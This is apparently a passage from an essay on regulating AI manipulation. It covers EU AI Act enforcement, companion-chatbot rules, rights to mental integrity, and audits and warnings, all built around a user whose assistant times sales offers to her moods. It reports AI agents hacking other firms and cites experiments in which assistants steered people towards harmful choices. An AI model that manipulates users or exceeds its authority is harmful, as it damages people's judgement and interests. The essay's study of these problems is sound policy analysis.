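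Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers a hacking case, not a case of manipulation. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to Article 5, and left the points on manipulation unchanged. On 2 December 2026, the day the new ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made these requests under another law, the Digital Services Act.

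For systems that weren't designed to make such images, the new ban depends partly on whether the result is foreseeable and reproducible. An inspector can test that by running the app, but to reproduce the timed note he would need Dora's history and a quarrel with her brother. Anyone may complain to the authorities about manipulation, but Dora has no reason to suspect it, because all she received was one truthful message.

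### Artificial friends and a right to one's own mind

Lawmakers have also begun to regulate companion chatbots, which have more time than most systems to learn about a person. China's rules for human-like AI services have been in effect since July 2026. The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. It would require providers of companion chatbots, and of some general chatbots, to avoid features that imitate personal relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent.

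This approach regulates product design, so nobody would have to prove that a particular message changed someone's decision. But Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for harm that may take a long time to appear. A two-week trial could miss that harm, but children would be exposed to the product while a two-year trial ran. The proposal also wouldn't protect adults like Dora.

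Some scholars, including Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany, want broader rights to mental integrity and cognitive liberty. Roughly, a right to mental integrity would protect a person's mind from harmful interference, and a right to cognitive liberty would protect the freedom to direct one's own thinking. Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects mental integrity alongside bodily integrity, and the 2026 amendment cites that article as one of the grounds for its new bans.

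Such rights would fill a gap. If the buyer pays Dora the full price, she may have no financial loss, but a right to direct her own thinking would let her object to what he did to her judgement. Critics reply that the rights are too vague to enforce, since ordinary influences such as her accountant's advice, a sermon or a sad song also change her mind. A court would have to decide which influences violate her rights, and would probably adopt tests for technique and distortion much like those in Article 5.

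The critics seem right about cases like the timed note, where it is hard to draw the line and prove what happened. The rights look more workable against intrusions that are easy to identify. The European Commission describes a game headset that reads brain activity and secretly gets the player to reveal bank details. A judge could recognize that as wrong without a theory of persuasion. Courts can also use vague rights to interpret more detailed laws, even if nobody could collect a fine under the rights themselves.

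### Auditing conversations

Dora can't see what the assistant does with other people, but an outside auditor might be able to check for her. The simplest method is to read transcripts for manipulative language, but Shen and colleagues found that automatic ratings of such language had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. A random sample can also miss the victims. If a chatbot mistreats only 2% of its users, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, an auditor who reads conversations with 100 random users has a 13% chance of seeing no victims. The auditor would find the problem sooner by using test accounts with the profiles of vulnerable people, provided they guessed the right profiles.

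An audit of when the assistant sends offers would need the company's records but very little reading. Suppose the assistant sends one offer to each of 1,000 users, and each user is upset on one evening in ten. If the timing is unrelated to users' moods, about 100 offers should arrive on evenings when the user is upset. The number would rarely exceed 120 by chance, so 300 would be hard to explain as coincidence.

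The company might still claim that upset people check their mail more often. To test this, the auditor could have the program run without mood information for a random half of users. If the pattern disappeared in that half, the program had been using their moods. This kind of audit could catch the buyer's method even though every note was true. Like the audit that George and colleagues proposed for steering by rewards, it depends on a company handing over honest records.

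### Warning the person

A warning takes effect only once the message has arrived. The AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines, and the European Commission presents the Act's transparency duties as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. But the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines on the Act's bans that some techniques may distort people's behaviour despite such notices.

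Experiments described earlier give reason for doubt. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study knew that their adviser was an AI, and the manipulative assistants still steered many of them towards harmful options. Suspicion didn't seem to help much either. In the financial problems, the manipulative assistant that aroused more suspicion was almost as effective as the other one. But this wasn't a test of warnings, because all the participants knew they were dealing with a machine, and the tactics may have won over some people while alerting others.

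A proper test would randomly assign people to groups that use the same manipulative assistant but see different notices. One group might learn only that the adviser is an AI, and another that a seller pays for it. The second notice should work better because it gives people a reason to discount particular advice. Dora would benefit most from a notice that the assistant chose this evening because she was upset. A dashboard showing the assistant's estimate of her mood might hint at this, if the company let her see it.

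Researchers would also have to measure how people respond to good advice after a warning. Suppose that five of every 100 messages Dora gets are harmful, and that a general warning makes her ignore a fifth of her messages at random. On average, she would avoid one harmful message and miss 19 useful ones. A warning is worth having only if it helps her tell harmful messages from useful ones.

Another option is a rule that lets Dora cancel the contract within two weeks. It would work without anyone detecting the manipulation or knowing what was in the model. The anger that the timed note relies on will probably have faded by the weekend, and she could talk to her brother and her accountant before the deadline. The rule would do less against the daily reminders, which could continue for the two weeks.
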